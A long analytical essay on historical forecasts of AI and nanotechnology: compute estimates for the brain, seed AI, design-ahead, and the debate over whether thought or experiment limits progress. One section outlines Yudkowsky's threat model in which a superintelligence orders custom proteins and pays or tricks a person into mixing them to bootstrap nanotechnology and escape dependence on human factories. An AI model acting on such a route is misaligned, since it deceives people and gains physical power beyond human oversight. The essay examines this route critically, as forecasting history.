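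| Add up the series | Infinite power after three more years, in about 2025 | No physical limit stops the doublings |

The date depends heavily on the first row. The same arithmetic gives about 2010 with Moravec's figure for the brain, or the 2040s if the starting point is a desktop computer instead of a supercomputer. Yudkowsky's numbers also changed. Hanson (1998), a mailing-list post titled *Singularity*, quotes a version of "Staring into the Singularity" in which computers don't reach human level until about 2035.

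The argument depends mostly on the third row, which assumes that someone has already solved the software problem and that chip factories and experiments speed up along with the designers. Damien Sullivan raised another objection in reply to Hanson. Engineers already used computers to lay out and test new chips, so the historical rate of progress already reflected the computers' help. He questioned why faster computers would cause an explosion later if they had been helping all along without causing one.

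Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, answered a similar objection ten years later. Suppose the chip maker Intel's engineers had to work with computers ten years out of date. He guessed that the doubling time would lengthen from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen, because computers were not what held the engineers back. Now suppose that the engineers are themselves programs running on Intel's chips. A chip twice as fast would double the speed of everything they do. He wrote this as an equation, with y for the time the engineers experience and t for time on the calendar:

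dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>, so y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant, and y becomes infinite at date C. For a doubling time of eighteen months, the wait is about 2.2 years, which is shorter than the three years in the 1996 version because speed rises continuously instead of jumping at the end of each period.

The reply answers Sullivan, but Yudkowsky did not believe the scenario. He had already called his arguments "totally implausible" in the 1996 letter, and in 2008 he called the eighteen-month doubling, known as Moore's law, a red herring for forecasting AI. He meant the calculation to show how feedback behaves, and it does that, but it cannot support a date.

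The argument needs nanotechnology only if ordinary chips stop improving before they are powerful enough for human-level machines. Eugene Leitl, another contributor to the Extropians' list, thought they would. He wrote in November 1996 that chips were already close to saturation, and that computers with many processors would bring one more jump before people had to wait for nanotechnology.

When Hanson criticized the argument in 1998, Yudkowsky admitted that he was no authority on nanotechnology. Drexler had assured him that very fast computers were possible, and if Drexler ever worried about programming them, Yudkowsky would assure him in return that this was the more probable half of the argument. The argument therefore depended on both men being right about their own fields. Yudkowsky made the bolder claim, because he thought he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within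 five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project.

### Search in place of insight

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed preparing a "brute-force seed AI" in case nanocomputers arrived before anyone had written a clever AI program. This is an example of design-ahead, the practice of designing things for assemblers to build, or for their products to run, before assemblers exist. The program would be too slow to be useful on ordinary computers, but on nanocomputers it would make up for its limited intelligence by trying vastly more possibilities. It would need just enough understanding to see which parts of itself needed improving, and each improvement would make it a little more intelligent, until it passed human level.

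Yudkowsky expected nanocomputers to be among the first things assemblers made. With an AI program ready to run on them, the Singularity might follow almost immediately.

His evidence was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He believed it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and suggested it was therefore about one billionth as smart as Kasparov. He had the speed wrong; IBM's figure was about 200 million positions a second, which makes the ratio a hundred million.

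More importantly, moves per second are a poor measure of computation. By Moravec's estimates, Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, about a thirtieth of the power of a human brain. Kasparov's brain did far more processing than Deep Blue on each move it considered. Moravec thought it plausible that a human brain could apply only about a thirtieth of its power to something as unnatural as chess, which would make the two players roughly equal in the computing power they applied to the game. If so, Deep Blue never had a hundred-million-fold surplus of hardware, and it gives little reason to think that such a surplus can substitute for understanding.

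Brute force also gives diminishing returns. Every extra move a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions by thirty or more. With a million times the hardware, a program that checks every line can look only about four moves further ahead, counting both players' moves. A graph published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows computer chess ratings rising in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and program quality grew exponentially.

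Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a program that searches for a better version of itself has to judge which changes make it more intelligent. If it judges wrongly, the whole search goes in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky's best reply was that human evolution, a blind search, did produce intelligence. But evolution ran through an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. He did not estimate how many operations a computer would need to repeat that search, so there was no way to tell whether even nanocomputers would be fast enough.

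Moravec had a better answer to the software problem. He argued that AI programs had tended to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers because faster computers made it practical for programs to learn. When common computers ran at 10 million instructions a second, programs for reading printed text depended on hand-written rules. At 100 million, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Programmers still had to write the software, but faster computers let them leave more of the work to the machine.

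### Copying a brain

Uploading offered a way around the software problem. To upload someone is to record the structure of their brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy. Nanotechnology was expected to supply instruments small enough to map every cell and connection, and computers fast enough to run the copy. Nobody would have to understand how intelligence works, because the computer would reproduce a brain that had already evolved it.

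Bostrom's high figure of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second is roughly what simulating every nerve cell separately would require. Merkle's desktop, corrected to 10<sup>19</sup> instructions a second, could run such a simulation at a hundred times normal speed, fitting a century of thought into a year. But the computing required depends on how much of each cell's chemistry matters. Bostrom noted that neuroscientists could use any amount of computing to simulate a single cell, but he expected simple standard parts to be enough. If he was right, a program might eventually replace whole blocks of a thousand cells with something that needs less computing, which would bring the total down towards Moravec's figure.

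A person copied into a computer would at first be faster than other people but no smarter. Yudkowsky thought this difference mattered, and wrote in 2008 that a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a human does in 95. But a fast copy of a good programmer could do a great deal of AI research or try altering its own mind, so uploading could also lead to smarter-than-human intelligence.

In *The Plan to Singularity* he also considered enlarging a living brain. If the brute-force program failed, doctors might attach tiny devices to individual nerve cells and try everything that could increase the brain's raw power, hoping to produce someone who could write a better AI program. This "emergency neurotranscendence", as he called it, would require nanomachines that work inside the body, which he thought would be much harder to make than nanotechnic weapons.

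### AI on ordinary chips

Nobody has built a nanocomputer, and AI developed without one. Vinge had written in 1993 that it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware matched the brain. Conventional chips eventually reached that level. The Frontier supercomputer passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 2022, ten times Yudkowsky's figure for the brain. By the arithmetic in his letter, computers would not have reached the brain's level until late 2021. Leitl was right that machines with many processors would bring a jump, but it took place over decades.

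Nanocomputers would still use far less power than existing supercomputers. The Frontier supercomputer draws about 21 megawatts, and by Drexler's figures a billion rod-logic computers would perform as many operations per second on 60 watts.

The brain estimates covered only the speed at which a machine would have to run to keep up with a person. They left out training, the heavy computation that modern AI requires first, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers in a network until it gives good answers. Developers now train leading models with very roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A brain would take about 32 years to perform that many at Bostrom's high figure, and about 32,000 years at Moravec's.

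So by the high estimate, training a leading model takes about as much processing as a person does by their thirties. This similarity can't settle which estimate is right, because an operation in a chip is different from a signal at a synapse, and a model reads far more text in training than anyone could in a lifetime.

Moravec came closest to describing how the software would be produced. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge sets of examples, and manufacturers to copy the results into many smaller machines. He wrongly thought that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human being, and that AI would have to wait for brain-sized computers that cost about $1,000. Companies have since spent far more than twenty million dollars on training single models, because they can run as many copies of each as they like.

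Bostrom also expected machines to learn, but he doubted backpropagation, the method that later succeeded. It works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and corrects the connection accordingly. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and "doesn't scale well". Developers now use it to train networks with billions of connections. A researcher with a nanocomputer in 1997 might have discovered sooner that backpropagation scales, by trying it on a large network. To that extent, a large increase in computing power could have done what Clemmensen expected.

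Nanocomputers would not have been enough to produce AI by themselves. Bostrom noted that a learning network also needs a suitable initial structure, which a faster computer does not supply. He and Moravec both expected AI to need a lot of hardware, and they were right that computers could reach estimates of the brain's computing power by the 2020s without assemblers.

Nanocomputers would have made the greatest difference to who could build AI. Merkle's desktop computer, built from Drexler's processors, would use about 600 watts, less than an electric kettle. If each instruction did the work of one training operation, the computer would complete 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in four months.

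## How AI was expected to produce nanotechnology

An assembler would need instructions for whatever it built. A machine of a billion atoms has far too many parts for people to lay out one by one, so Drexler expected software to do most of the design work. Later writers expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to invent the assembler as well, perhaps within days.

### Automated engineering and design-ahead

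In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divided artificial intelligence into social AI, which would deal with people, and technical AI, which would deal with physical things. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is a test of social AI. A program could design excellent bearings even though it would fail this test. It needs a statement of what the bearing has to do, a model of how the atoms behave, and a way to score each attempt. It can then vary its designs, try them in simulation, and keep the best.

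Drexler called this automated engineering. His favourite example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb and could revise them. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet of imaginary warships that won a national war-game tournament against human players. It had also designed new three-dimensional circuit elements. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the tournament because he had weeded out the program's bad ideas every morning. Eurisko is therefore good evidence that a narrow program can help an engineer, but much weaker evidence that it can replace one.

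The argument also relied on speed. Drexler estimated that an electronic device organized like a brain would think about a million times faster than a person, so it would do a year of engineering in half a minute.

Automated engineering systems could design devices before assemblers existed to build them, a practice called design-ahead. *Nanosystems* is an example, as is the artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this cell in the essay *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. The cell is a hollow diamond or sapphire sphere a micron across, filled with compressed gas. Freitas calculated that the shell would withstand 100,000 atmospheres but set the gas pressure at only 1,000. At that pressure, the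 cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours.

The hundredfold margin shows how a designer can work without experiments, because the shell still holds if the estimate of its strength is wrong by a factor of ten. But a safety margin helps only with quantities such as strength or heat, not with finding a series of chemical reactions that will build the shell. Freitas's design leaves that problem to the assembler.

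*Nanotech and AI*, an unsigned Foresight Institute post from about 2009, said that Drexler's forecast of automated design had come true so early that people took it for granted. Nobody could design a modern chip with pencil and paper. In the 1990s the post's writer had built a program that designed a microprocessor from a list of the instructions it should carry out, and colleagues were already calling such work "design automation" instead of AI. Drexler was right that design software did not need general intelligence, but chip designers use components that factories have made and measured billions of times, and no one has measured the components of an assembler.

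### A backlog of designs

If automated engineering arrives before assemblers, the length of the gap between them matters. Billy Brown based a set of forecasts on this point in *Major Technologies*, a post to the Extropians' list on 8 January 1999.

| Scenario | What comes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Transcendence | An AI that can keep improving its own intelligence | It decides the fate of humanity |
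| Nanotech Doomsday | Automated engineering, well before the first assembler | Society is overturned at once, probably with nanowar |
| Hard Takeoff | Automated engineering and assemblers, together | Almost all technology improves as fast as computers have; superintelligence within a decade |
| Soft Takeoff | Assemblers, before good design software or fast computers | Nanotechnology matures over decades |

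Brown bet on the Hard Takeoff, with a side bet on AI Transcendence. In both the Doomsday and the Hard Takeoff, computers fast enough to design advanced nanotechnology exist years before the first assembler. The two scenarios differ in whether anyone has good design software for those computers. Brown did not explain why early software should be so dangerous, but design-ahead suggests a reason. Years of software use could produce many finished designs, including weapons, that nobody could build until the first general-purpose assembler made them all buildable at once. This backlog would not form if software and assemblers improved together.

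Yudkowsky replied within about an hour that he would "reverse the outcomes". He argued that if nanotechnology arrived fully mature, whoever had it could take over the world without much trouble, and could even evacuate the planet in an emergency. Primitive nanotechnology, which he expected to come first, would leave several rivals competing with "half-baked weapons" and lead to war.

Brown largely agreed. He now described a danger zone in the pace of change, where technology changes faster than institutions can adapt but the inventor cannot solve every problem alone, and frightened governments are likely to do something disastrous. If change is slower, institutions have time to adapt, and if it is faster, the leader moves too quickly for anyone else to threaten it. Brown also doubted that mature nanotechnology could arrive all at once, because the computers needed to design it would require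 either primitive nanotechnology or many decades of ordinary progress in chips. If automated engineering turned out to be easy enough to get around this, he thought, a seed AI would also be feasible, and the world would be in his first scenario.

Arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's point about speed. Suppose one country starts three months ahead of its rivals. If its factories double in number every month, it will have eight times as many by the time the others start, and a determined coalition might still resist it. If they double every day, they will have doubled ninety times by then, and the lead will be decisive because only raw materials will limit what the country can build.

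But the argument assumes that one country is well ahead of its rivals. A backlog of designs could erase that lead, since several countries might have similar software and designs, and spies can copy files more easily than factories. Mature nanotechnology would then reach several rivals at nearly the same time, which is closer to Brown's original Doomsday than to Yudkowsky's quick victory. Even if one country did win quickly, a takeover "without much fuss" would be a good outcome only if that country could be trusted.

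Brown's scenario also has a weakness, because the designs have to work on a machine that nobody had when the software produced them. An early assembler could probably carry out only a few reactions on a few materials. Most of the designs would have to wait for better assemblers, so the products would appear over years, and the first ones would be primitive. On this point Yudkowsky's guess looks better than Brown's.

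Automated engineering did arrive long before assemblers, as the Doomsday scenario assumed, but the backlog of designs has hardly begun to form. The published designs for machine parts are mostly small projects by enthusiasts, such as a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms and a positioning device of 2,596. Companies have had little reason to pay for designs they cannot build.

### From proteins to assemblers

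In Brown's scenarios people still build the first assembler. Yudkowsky later argued that a superintelligence could do it by itself, starting with nothing more than an Internet connection. Yudkowsky (2008) set out the route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In outline:

1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs.
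2. It orders the corresponding molecules from commercial laboratories, which already sold custom DNA and proteins by post.
3. It pays or tricks someone into mixing what arrives.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that works in water and, like a ribosome, follows instructions from outside.
5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has self-replicating molecular nanotechnology.

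The early steps follow the path from proteins to assemblers that Drexler had proposed in 1981, with an AI in place of generations of engineers. Yudkowsky imagined that the whole sequence might take about a week. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that time, and he expected it to find a better plan than his. He chose nanotechnology as the goal because molecular machines work very quickly and atoms are precise, ready-made parts available everywhere. An AI with nanotechnology would no longer need to wait for human factories.

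On this timetable, nearly everything would have to work the first time. Yudkowsky noted that some laboratories promised delivery within 72 hours, so a week allows about two orders. Most of the technical progress also falls within the fifth step, including the change from soft proteins to stiff machines, and the chapter doesn't describe the stages in between.

Yudkowsky and Soares think proteins could be used to build machines from stiffer materials. They point to algae, which are solar-powered factories a micron wide that copy themselves in less than a day, as evidence that such machines can exist. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, but evolution uses proteins because a small mutation often leaves a protein that still works and can be improved further. Evolution also has to reach each design through small changes that are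 useful at every stage, and half of a molecular arm is useless. An engineer is free of both restrictions. Ribosomes already make other materials indirectly, by making the proteins that lay down bone, and better-designed proteins might similarly make the first parts of a stiffer machine.

This is a good argument that biology is not the limit of what molecular machines can do, but it offers little evidence about how long the work would take. For that, the two authors rely on what they call their best guess, which is that such engineering is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing need not last very long. They keep this guess out of their main argument. They also don't give the AI in their book's takeover story any general ability to build with atomic precision, because they think a superintelligence would win without it.

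Critics have asked whether that retreat should weaken their case. In the comments on a sceptical essay, one reader compared the situation to someone who says a ship's boilers will explode, hears from an expert that the boilers are sound, and then says the ship will hit a sandbank. The ship may still sink, but passengers should be a little less worried. Another reader replied that the original fear was of a saboteur, and the boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do. The first reader has the stronger argument, up to a point, because people usually offer their clearest example first, so its failure is some evidence against the general claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other routes to disaster there are, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there are a great many.

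### Whether thought or experiment sets the pace

The sceptical essay, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), was written by a computational physicist under a pseudonym. Its title uses a phrase of Yudkowsky's for bacterium-sized machines made of diamond-like material. The essay describes what happened when Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators, who hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030, tried to move from theory to experiment in the 2000s. Moriarty, the physicist who had criticized *Nanosystems* in the Nottingham debate, joined them to do the laboratory work, and gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that he could not have told whether an operation had worked. Years of calculations about the best tool for placing carbon on diamond had not addressed this problem, and were of no use until someone solved it.

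The calculations also gave conflicting results. In one set of simulations, a tool containing germanium left its pair of carbon atoms on the diamond in only one attempt out of five. In a later, more advanced set, it succeeded every time. titotal argued that this uncertainty is unavoidable. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few particles, so every practical method is an approximation, and only an experiment can show whether the approximation was good enough. titotal concluded that, at the present rate of research, Drexler's nanofactories are at least sixty years away, if they are possible at all.

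The essay called this line of research fairly dead, but that description is now out of date. In 2026, CBN Nano Technologies placed carbon atoms mechanically, using silicon instead of diamond and a tool of the same general kind. Its results support both sides of the argument. The theorists had picked a promising tool years before anyone could use it, but the experimenters had to find out for themselves which conditions made it reliable.

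Several readers objected that titotal had estimated how fast people would do the work, when the question was about superintelligence. The essay's analysis of AI does mostly cover the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion. Its shorter argument about more advanced AI is that someone has to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment, and that a laboratory automated to do all this would be a huge project, which the AI would have to finish without nanotechnology. One reader replied that a simulation lasting weeks or months would not be much of an obstacle to an AI that could wait. This is a fair point, but an AI that waited that long would miss the one-week timetable.

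A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree. Let H be the years that human researchers would spend thinking and E the years they would spend building equipment and waiting for results. An AI that thinks s times faster, and gets by with 1/p of the experimental time, would need

T = H/s + E/p

If titotal's sixty years divide equally between thinking and experiments, an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster does the thinking in about a day, but the experiments still take thirty years if p is 1. To finish the project in one year, the AI must cut the experimental time thirtyfold. To finish in a week, including the day of thinking, it must cut that time about 1,850-fold. Thinking even faster would save at most about a day, so the dispute is about p.

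Yudkowsky and Soares accept the form of this argument. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of their supplement, they compare it to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel. Travelling ten times faster cuts the whole trip only to 72 minutes. But they expect p to be large, because a clever researcher can get more from old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever way an uncertain question turns out. They point out that engineers do this with space probes, which are too expensive to build by trial and error.

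The historical examples used to argue that AI could produce nanotechnology give less support than proponents suggest. The Human Genome Project finished two years, or 13 percent, ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, partly because researchers improved their methods along the way. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little data, but he was looking for one compact law. Designing an assembler depends on many separate facts about how particular molecules behave on particular surfaces, and these are harder to derive from one another.

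The space probe raises a similar difficulty, which *Making Nanobots Isn't a One-Shot Process*, another forum essay, illustrates with circuit boards. An experienced engineer can design a new board that works the first time because its chips behave exactly as documented. Nanomachines have no such parts yet. The essay argues that an AI would need good laboratories and a series of failed prototypes, and that people could delay it for years by refusing to provide them. It also lists developments that would weaken this conclusion, including general-purpose robots, automated factories and better biotechnology.

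Yudkowsky replied that people had used the same style of argument against him in 2008, saying that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. He had considered folding the hardest step in his route to nanotechnology, and had claimed only that an AI could pick out some proteins that fold predictably. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program far short of superintelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins without simulating every atom.

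AlphaFold is Yudkowsky's best evidence, and it should make critics more careful about saying what cannot be calculated. But AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of well over a hundred thousand protein structures, which laboratories had taken half a century to measure. Yudkowsky himself described it as finding patterns in an existing database. No such archive exists for reactions at the tip of a molecular tool. Other readers pointed out that AlphaFold's predictions are still uncertain for some regions of many proteins, and that small errors add up in a machine with many parts.

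### Protein design and automated laboratories

Laboratory tests of AI-designed proteins now directly measure how often an AI's molecular designs work. The American company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its Chai-2 program had designed up to twenty antibodies for each of 52 targets. About 16 percent of the designs bound to their target, and at least one design worked for half the targets. A round of design and testing took less than two weeks.

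Earlier methods often had to test thousands of candidates or more, so p has already risen a great deal for this one task. Five out of six designs still failed, but that hardly matters for an antibody because the researchers can throw the failures away. If a machine had ten new parts that all had to work, and each had a 16 percent chance of working, only about one attempt in 90 million would produce a working machine. An AI could avoid this by testing each part separately, as human engineers do, but each round of testing would add days or weeks.

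Automated laboratories could shorten those rounds. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model planned experiments on making protein outside living cells, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After more than 36,000 different reactions, it had cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent. People still had to handle the chemicals. The project shows that an AI can run many tests in parallel, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but GPT-5 needed tens of thousands of tests to improve a process that biologists already understood well. GPT-5 is not a superintelligence, and a better model might have needed far fewer tests.

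Both results concern the part of the route that takes place in water, with molecules that biology already makes. They make Yudkowsky's first four steps look much more plausible than they did in 2008. They do less to support the fifth, since nobody has used an AI-designed protein to build a stiff machine part. Oak Ridge's AI system for moving single molecules is closer to mechanosynthesis, but it works with one microscope tip at a time.

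Drexler's view falls between the two camps. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that the difficulty of protein design delayed his 1981 plan for forty years and that AI has removed this obstacle. He expects design to be the bottleneck again at later stages, and the pace to depend on AI. This puts him nearer to Yudkowsky on what limits progress. But he says the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. He gives no date, and regards nanotechnology as less important than AI.

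*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) complains that hardly anyone has tried to work out how long an AI would take to develop technologies like nanotechnology. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology after "a year or two". Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, thinks researchers have carefully studied the idea that AIs may improve very quickly once they do all AI research, but almost no one has studied how much work a particular invention needs. It found only one public estimate of this kind, which concerns solar power.

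They propose starting with something easier to imagine than a superintelligence: a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If a detailed engineering plan showed that these AIs could build assemblers within a few years, more intelligent AIs presumably could too. If it showed that they could not, the plan would at least identify which experiments take so long, and people could then argue about whether a more intelligent AI could skip them.

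## Why both technologies were forecast for the same decades

In the late 1990s, people who followed both fields commonly expected assemblers around 2015 and human-level AI around 2020. Both dates fell within the 2005 to 2030 range that Vinge had given for superhuman intelligence. Nobody had a tested model of how either technology would develop, so forecasters relied on the progress of computer chips, the opinions of specialists and the latest laboratory news.

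### One trend, two dates

If the number of transistors on a given area doubles every eighteen months, the width of each part halves every three years. Drexler told *Wired* in 1993 that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to the size of molecules, according to a database of early predictions at Elon University.

A simple calculation reproduces this date. The smallest features on the chips of 1993 were about 500 nanometres wide. If their width halved every three years, after twenty-two years they would be about 3 nanometres wide, the size of a fairly large molecule.

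The same trend also gives a date for AI. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows about 26,000-fold in twenty-two years. The fastest supercomputers of 1993 performed about 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second, so those of 2015 would perform nearly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which is within the range of estimates for the human brain. Forecasters who extended the chip trend therefore predicted that components would shrink to the size of a molecule and computers would match the power of a brain at about the same time, although the two thresholds are unrelated.

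Bostrom made a calculation of this kind in 1998. He expected computers to reach his low estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and his high estimate between 2015 and 2024, depending on how fast they improved. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Moravec expected cheap machines with the computing power of a human brain in the 2020s.

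The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend furthest. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress in general is exponential. He has long predicted that an AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a review of his forecasts, he had settled detailed rules by 2002 for the test that the 2029 machine must pass.

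Some writers linked the two technologies more closely by arguing that chips could not keep improving without molecular machines. The blog essay *How long?* (2008) calls "I don't know" the scientifically correct answer to its title question, then states that people will have to develop molecular manufacturing between 2010 and 2020 to keep computer hardware improving on schedule. This describes what the chip industry would need, and it is a forecast only if the schedule is bound to hold.

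Slater, in *Living Without Moore's Law*, thought that progress in chips might stagnate in the same decade. MIT Technology Review's *nano hype* gave 2014 as a widely accepted date for silicon reaching its limits, and compared molecular computers to the cavalry arriving just in time in a John Wayne film.

Chip makers kept improving silicon without assemblers, by using new transistor shapes and shorter wavelengths of light. They now sell "2-nanometre" chips, but the name is only a label, and neighbouring transistor gates are still more than 40 nanometres apart.

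### Experts and laboratory news

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky cited a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015. In 1993, Drexler had given the same year for molecule-sized devices, so this expert opinion may have been another extrapolation of the chip trend.

Experts also tended to be most confident about their own projects. In 2005 Douglas Lenat, who had written Eurisko, told *New Scientist* that a singularity would happen in less than ten years. He based this on his program Cyc, which held about three million statements of common-sense knowledge and which he thought would soon be able to collect more by itself.

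The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in 2002 to prepare for molecular manufacturing, commented on Lenat's prediction in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The Center said it had no expertise in AI, but called molecular manufacturing likely within ten years. A reader who trusted Lenat on AI and the Center on molecular manufacturing would have expected both technologies by 2015, though both forecasters had a stake in what they were predicting.

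In 2003 the center thought that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015, and almost certainly would by 2020. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, pushed these dates back by about five years. He reported remarkable progress in the technologies that might lead to a nanofactory, but the center still thought the goal was about as far away as it had seemed in 2003.

Treder took comfort in his belief that mainstream scientists had moved toward earlier dates, from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", though he cited no survey for this. Even if he was right, their dates and his were converging on a later year than the center had first announced.

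Yudkowsky took laboratory news as a sign that nanotechnology was accelerating. He recalled a time when nobody had spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms and people still argued over whether a machine could make chemical bonds mechanically. After a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments, he moved his middle estimate for nanotechnology from 2012 to 2010 or earlier.

News of this kind is a poor reason to change a date. A forecast that assumes steady progress already includes a normal number of breakthroughs, so only an unusual number should bring it forward. Newspapers also report successful experiments far more often than stalled projects. And most of the money for nanotechnology went to materials and electronics. Smalley, who later became a critic of assemblers, directed the new $33 million centre at Rice University, which MIT Technology Review described as part of a movement that was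 turning the fantasy of manipulating single atoms into reality.

Yudkowsky's dates moved a good deal in about a year. In *Major Technologies*, a January post, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology "a wild card" that might arrive at any time or never. He wrote only that everything should be over, one way or the other, by 2025, with 2005 and 2040 as the limits. In August he was using 2015 for nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* gives 2012, then 2010, and in another chapter a deadline that looked more like 2005, although no experiment in those months had brought assemblers anywhere near ten years closer.

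### "Current Rate No Singularity"

*The Plan to Singularity* contains the most explicit method. Yudkowsky dated each technology in "CRNS" (Current Rate No Singularity) time, the year it would arrive if progress continued at the current rate, nobody intervened, and none of the other technologies on his list had come into play. The date for AI, for example, assumes that researchers have no nanocomputers.

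He estimated when nanotechnology would arrive by interpolating between experts' guesses and adjusting for developments since 1995. He gave it a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 percent chance between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the middle. Drexler's date of 2015 was at the late end of the narrower range. He put AI at 2020, uploading at 2040, and uploading for everyone at 2060. He expected people whose brains had been altered in childhood to improve their thinking to begin contributing in 2030.

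Yudkowsky used these dates to identify deadlines. He thought that with enough effort an AI due in 2020 might still arrive before nanotechnology due in 2010, but that uploading had no chance of doing so, and he set his target for AI accordingly. The "no other technology" condition is sensible for this purpose because it shows how far each project has to go by its own efforts.

The 2040 date for uploading was poorly supported. In August 1999 Yudkowsky attributed it to a paper by Merkle, which he remembered as giving the estimate "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". Another member of the Extropians' list, who wrote as "den Otter", looked up the paper and found no such statement. Merkle had written that researchers could determine the structure of a human brain with about a billion dollars and the technology of the next ten to twenty years. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading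 (was IA vs AI)*, admitted that den Otter was right, but still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere. The date stayed in *The Plan to Singularity*.

### What the condition hides

Den Otter had also noticed an apparent contradiction. Yudkowsky expected almost everything Drexler had ever described within a year of the first assembler, yet left twenty-five years between assemblers and uploading. Yudkowsky replied that the 2040 date excluded nanotechnology by definition. Once nanotechnology existed, he expected spaceships in six months, a working lunar colony in two years and uploading in four.

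A simple formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose nanotechnology arrives in year N and speeds up work on another technology k times. If that technology has a CRNS date of D, it will actually arrive in

N + (D − N)/k

If nanotechnology arrives in 2015 and uploading then takes four years instead of twenty-five, k is about 6. If assemblers sped up AI research by the same factor, an AI due in 2020 would arrive less than a year after them. CRNS dates therefore make the technologies look much further apart than Yudkowsky believed they would be.

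The formula also helps to explain why so many people expected both technologies in the same decades. Anyone who thinks that assemblers lead quickly to AI, and AI to assemblers, will forecast them close together, whatever dates they would have given each one separately. The forecasts then agree because of that belief, so their agreement cannot be evidence for it. An error in one forecast also affects the other, because a delay in the first technology delays its help with the second.

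In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil reasoned that nanotechnology and AI researchers would use the best tools from each other's fields, so the two technologies would advance together. He expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029. His reasoning is plausible, but it makes the two forecasts harder to check separately, since each relies on progress in the other field.

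The condition causes the fewest problems for the forecast of whichever technology comes first, because no other technology on the list has arrived to speed it up. Even that forecast is not fully reliable, because a list that treats AI as either arrived or not arrived leaves out programs like AlphaFold, which sped up protein design despite being far from human-level AI.

### The estimate of March 1999

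In March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". In the same passage, which den Otter quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humans and put nanowar before 2015. He thought nanowar might come as early as 2003, and that his own AI project, then called Elisson, might succeed as early as 2006.

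The 30 percent is the chance of surviving every risk combined. A few days later, Yudkowsky defended his outlook by saying that people might learn to live with military nanotechnology, come to the verge of building a seed AI, and "get wiped out by a comet". He also saw a large danger in AI itself, calling humanity's treatment by superintelligent beings a "fifty-fifty coinflip" in a passage that Billy Brown quoted from the same discussion. Even so, he thought superintelligence offered about ten times as much hope as all the other happy outcomes together.

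These statements allow a rough reconstruction. Let x be the chance that superintelligence arrives before some other catastrophe. It then saves humanity with probability x/2, and the other happy outcomes add a tenth of that:

1.1 × x/2 = 0.30, so x ≈ 0.55

These figures imply a probability of about 27 percent that superintelligence destroys humanity and about 43 percent that something else does, including nanowar. The second probability is higher than 43 percent if the chance of survival is below 30 percent, as Yudkowsky suspected. He probably regarded nanotechnology as the greatest single danger, but he did not give it a 70 percent chance of killing everyone.

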